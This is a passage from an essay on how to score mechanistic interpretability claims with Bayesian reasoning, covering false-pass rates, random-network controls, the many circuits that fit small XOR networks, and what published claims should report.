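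Strict rejection also prevents researchers from explaining away every failure. Suppose the analyst responds to her failed ablation by saying that compensation was certain all along. P(F | T) then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86, the same as P(F | not-T), and her claim loses no probability. But a successful ablation would then have had a probability of 0.14 whether or not T was true, so it could not have supported the claim. If she has to write down her probability of compensation before the test, she can't count a success as support and also dismiss a failure this way. As with any rescue, she also needs evidence for the compensation beyond the failure it is meant to explain.

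Rejecting every claim that fails its ablation discards true claims as well as false ones. In the illustrative figures, 60 of every 100 claims tested are true, and this policy would reject about 34 false claims and 18 true ones. That may be sensible for a company deciding whether to rely on an interpretation for safety. But researchers who used the same policy to decide what to investigate next would have abandoned the Name Movers just before the discovery of their backups.

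With graded scores, a claim that fails a test need not be rejected, but a high score can also mislead. Wang and colleagues built a simplified circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their main circuit's was off by 0.46. Yet knocking out heads at random showed that the simplified circuit was incomplete.

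## Scoring an interpretability claim that passes its test

To score a claim that passes a test, a researcher needs to know how often false claims pass the same test. Wang and colleagues' simplified circuit, for example, closely matched the model's logit difference even though it was incomplete, so someone could have cited that match as evidence that the circuit was complete.

If true claims always pass, a pass multiplies the odds of T by a factor of 1 divided by the false-pass rate.

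| False-pass rate | Factor | Score | T after a pass, starting at 0.60 | T after a pass, starting at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.15 bits | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 bit | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 20 | 4.32 bits | 0.97 | 0.51 |

A failure would refute T in every row, because true claims never fail. A researcher therefore can't infer how strongly a pass supports T from how damaging a failure would have been. A pass can also be strong evidence for T when a failure would be only weak evidence against it. If 60% of true claims and 3% of false ones pass, a pass again multiplies the odds by 20, while a failure multiplies them by only 0.41.

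The analyst who ablated three heads had put the probability of a pass at 0.707 if her claim was true and 0.14 if it was false. A pass would have multiplied the odds of her claim by about 5 and raised its probability from 0.60 to 0.88.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 20 false claims each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

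*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, can still look plausible after researchers randomize the weights. Probes can recover information from random networks, and exhaustive searches of small ones have found several incompatible circuits. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations of random networks.

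Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as combinations of features, with only a few active at a time. Thomas Heap and colleagues found features that looked interpretable even in random transformers. Researchers often have a language model describe a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature activates. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that these scores can be high even for random structure. They add that many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so a low reconstruction error does not identify the right set.

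These findings show that false passes occur, but to score a pass, a researcher also needs to know how often they occur in her own test.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Méloux and colleagues propose applying the same method to the trained network and to copies with randomized weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

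With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a finding passes at the usual 0.05 level only if the trained network beats every copy. The method searches each copy from scratch, so the comparison accounts for the possibility that the method finds patterns in any network.

They tried this on probes of BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes of the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, they probed the small language model Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. Here they randomized the later computations but kept the trained vectors for the words, and the trained model's final layers clearly beat the copies. (Their figures for the earlier layers contain a mistake, since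 they describe a change in R² from 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.)

A sentiment probe can succeed on a network with random weights because the network still responds differently to different words, and the probe can learn which responses go with words like "terrible". Since sentiment can be decoded from the random network too, that network is a proper negative control for the claim that training taught the model to represent sentiment, but not for the claim that sentiment can be decoded from this layer.

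Méloux and colleagues call the elimination of such artifacts a very low bar. Suppose an analyst claims that a model uses the sentiment information in a certain layer. If she is wrong, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the layer contains no more than a random one would, and an 80% chance that training put the information there but later layers ignore it. Her probe passes 5% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second:

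P(pass | not-T) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73

Even if true claims always pass, a pass multiplies her odds by only 1.37. If she considered only random networks, she would wrongly multiply them by 20.

Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test explanations against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes, and to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what forms it may take and how to measure its errors. These choices determine whether an explanation is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data could single it out.

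### How many explanations fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search extensively. They trained them on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

One of their two searches began with circuits. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. An interpretation of the circuit passed if it assigned every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's activations.

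In the other search, the researchers began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that carried out its steps. They tested each match with Geiger and colleagues' version of causal abstraction. A match passed if the network and the algorithm always gave the same output.

In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits passed. They averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The other search tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches. With inputs x and y, one algorithm computes "x or y, but not both x and y", and the other computes "x and not y, or y and not x". Both matched the same network, each in several places.

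The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced these numbers but did not make the explanation unique.

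They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

These counts partly reflect lenient criteria. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has little to get right. The researchers also allowed circuits to have superfluous parts, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because a very different rival may need only one more neuron. It is also unclear how many explanations would meet the criteria in a large language model, where nobody can check them all.

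### Twenty explanations that all pass

Suppose there are 20 possible explanations of a behavior, exactly one of them is true, and each starts with a probability of 0.05. All of them pass, and this result is equally probable whichever one is true. Calling that probability c, the new probability of the first explanation is

P(E₁ | all pass) = 0.05c / (20 × 0.05c) = 0.05

Each explanation stays at 5%. More data of the same kind will not change this, because all 20 predict the data equally well. A researcher who tested only the first explanation might report a perfect score without realizing that the other 19 would have achieved it too.

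A pass can still support the group as a whole. Suppose the researcher starts with a 0.5 probability that one of the 20 claims is right and 0.5 that none is. The claims are certain to all pass if one is right, and have a 0.05 probability of all passing if none is. After they pass, the probability that one is right is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 0.95, but each claim's probability is still below 0.05.

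Raising an explanation's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 requires multiplying its odds by 361. If the true explanation always passes, two independent tests that its rivals pass 5% of the time would be enough. If the rivals pass each test 90% of the time, it would take 56 independent tests.

### When several explanations can be true

This calculation assumes that only one explanation can be true. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism reply that several good explanations often coexist because they answer different questions or describe a system at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept this in general, but the explanations they counted address the same question in the same way and still disagree about the algorithm or its location.

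Whether coexistence changes the score depends on what the researcher claims. "This algorithm matches these neurons under causal abstraction" can be true of all 159 matches at once, so they do not have to share the probability. If the code is correct, a perfect result on every possible input establishes such a claim. A second match refutes the claim "this is the only algorithm that matches". The 5% applies to a claim that excludes the other matches, such as "the network uses this algorithm and no other".

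Explanations at different levels can also be true together. Suppose 12 of the 20 explanations imply that some neuron in the first layer computes OR, and the other eight imply that none does. The claim that one does then has a probability of 0.60, although no complete explanation has a probability above 0.05. A researcher can often make a well-supported claim by stating only what most of the surviving explanations have in common.

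The purpose of an explanation also matters. If 4 of the 20 explanations imply that the network will fail on noisy inputs and the rest imply that it won't, the probability of failure is 0.20, and an engineer can use that figure without knowing which explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation always depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it and how precise it has to be. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

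But a change of purpose only justifies scoring a different claim, and cannot raise the original claim's score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly says that researchers may choose what they want explained, but once they have chosen, how well an explanation does is objective.

### Would a pass be a miracle if the explanation were wrong?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic that tests can uncover a model's own mechanism. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. In their view, a mechanistic explanation must also be falsifiable, refer to real entities and trace causes through the model without gaps.

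They adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up when researchers intervene, its being badly wrong would be a remarkable coincidence. They conclude that a circuit that passes Shi and colleagues' statistical tests probably resembles the model's own mechanism, though they admit in a footnote that the significance levels used in practice may be far too weak for this.

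In Bayesian terms, saying that a pass would be a miracle if the explanation were false means that P(pass | not-T) is very low. The argument is good when that probability is low and the explanation was not too improbable before the test. With a false-pass rate of 5%, passing raises an explanation's probability from 0.05 to only 0.51. In the XOR experiments, rival explanations passed checks of both the internals and the output, which suggests that the false-pass rate can be high. Shi and colleagues' tests mostly compare how well circuits perform, so they cannot distinguish explanations that identify the same components but assign them different computations.

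Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that each model has a unique explanation. The XOR results do not disprove this, since a network may have one true mechanism that the tests fail to single out. But a researcher can't give one candidate explanation a higher score than the others until she finds a test on which they differ.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues describe what different kinds of evidence support, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

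| Result | What it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusals | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompts |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change works for that prompt | It works for other prompts |

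They consider claims of the third kind largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about an exact change to the activations, because a researcher can make that change and run the same prompt again. It is more reasonable for claims about what the model would have done if it had represented the request as more harmful, because the researcher must first know which activations represent the request's harmfulness.

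A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. For example, a paper might describe "the circuit" for a task when its experiments showed only that one circuit was sufficient. According to the study, this is evidence about wording and does not make the findings untrustworthy.

The figure of one half is uncertain. Language models did the rating, and their agreement about the strength of the wording fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. The model behind the main ratings found a gap in 53.5% of claims, but in only 41.9% when the researchers reran it through an automated procedure. The rules also treated "encodes" and "represents" as strong causal claims, even when hedged, as in "may encode".

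### What a published claim should report

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed and the explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Researchers should also report how often the test passes on positive and negative controls, and how many controls they ran, so that readers can score a pass. Networks with a known, built-in algorithm can serve as positive controls. The negative controls should include trained networks for which the claim is false, because random networks may be too easy to reject.

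Researchers should also list every rival explanation they tested, including those that passed. Suppose a researcher has seven equally probable explanations, exactly one of which is true. In her controls, the test passes 90% of true explanations and 15% of false ones. Her preferred explanation passes. If the results for false explanations are independent of one another, its probability depends on the rivals as follows:

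| Results for the six rivals | Probability of her explanation |
|---|---|
| She did not test them | 0.50 |
| All six failed | 0.89 |
| Two passed and four failed | 0.32 |

If she reports only that her own explanation passed, readers will assign it a probability of 0.50, even if she knows that two rivals also passed and that the correct probability is 0.32.
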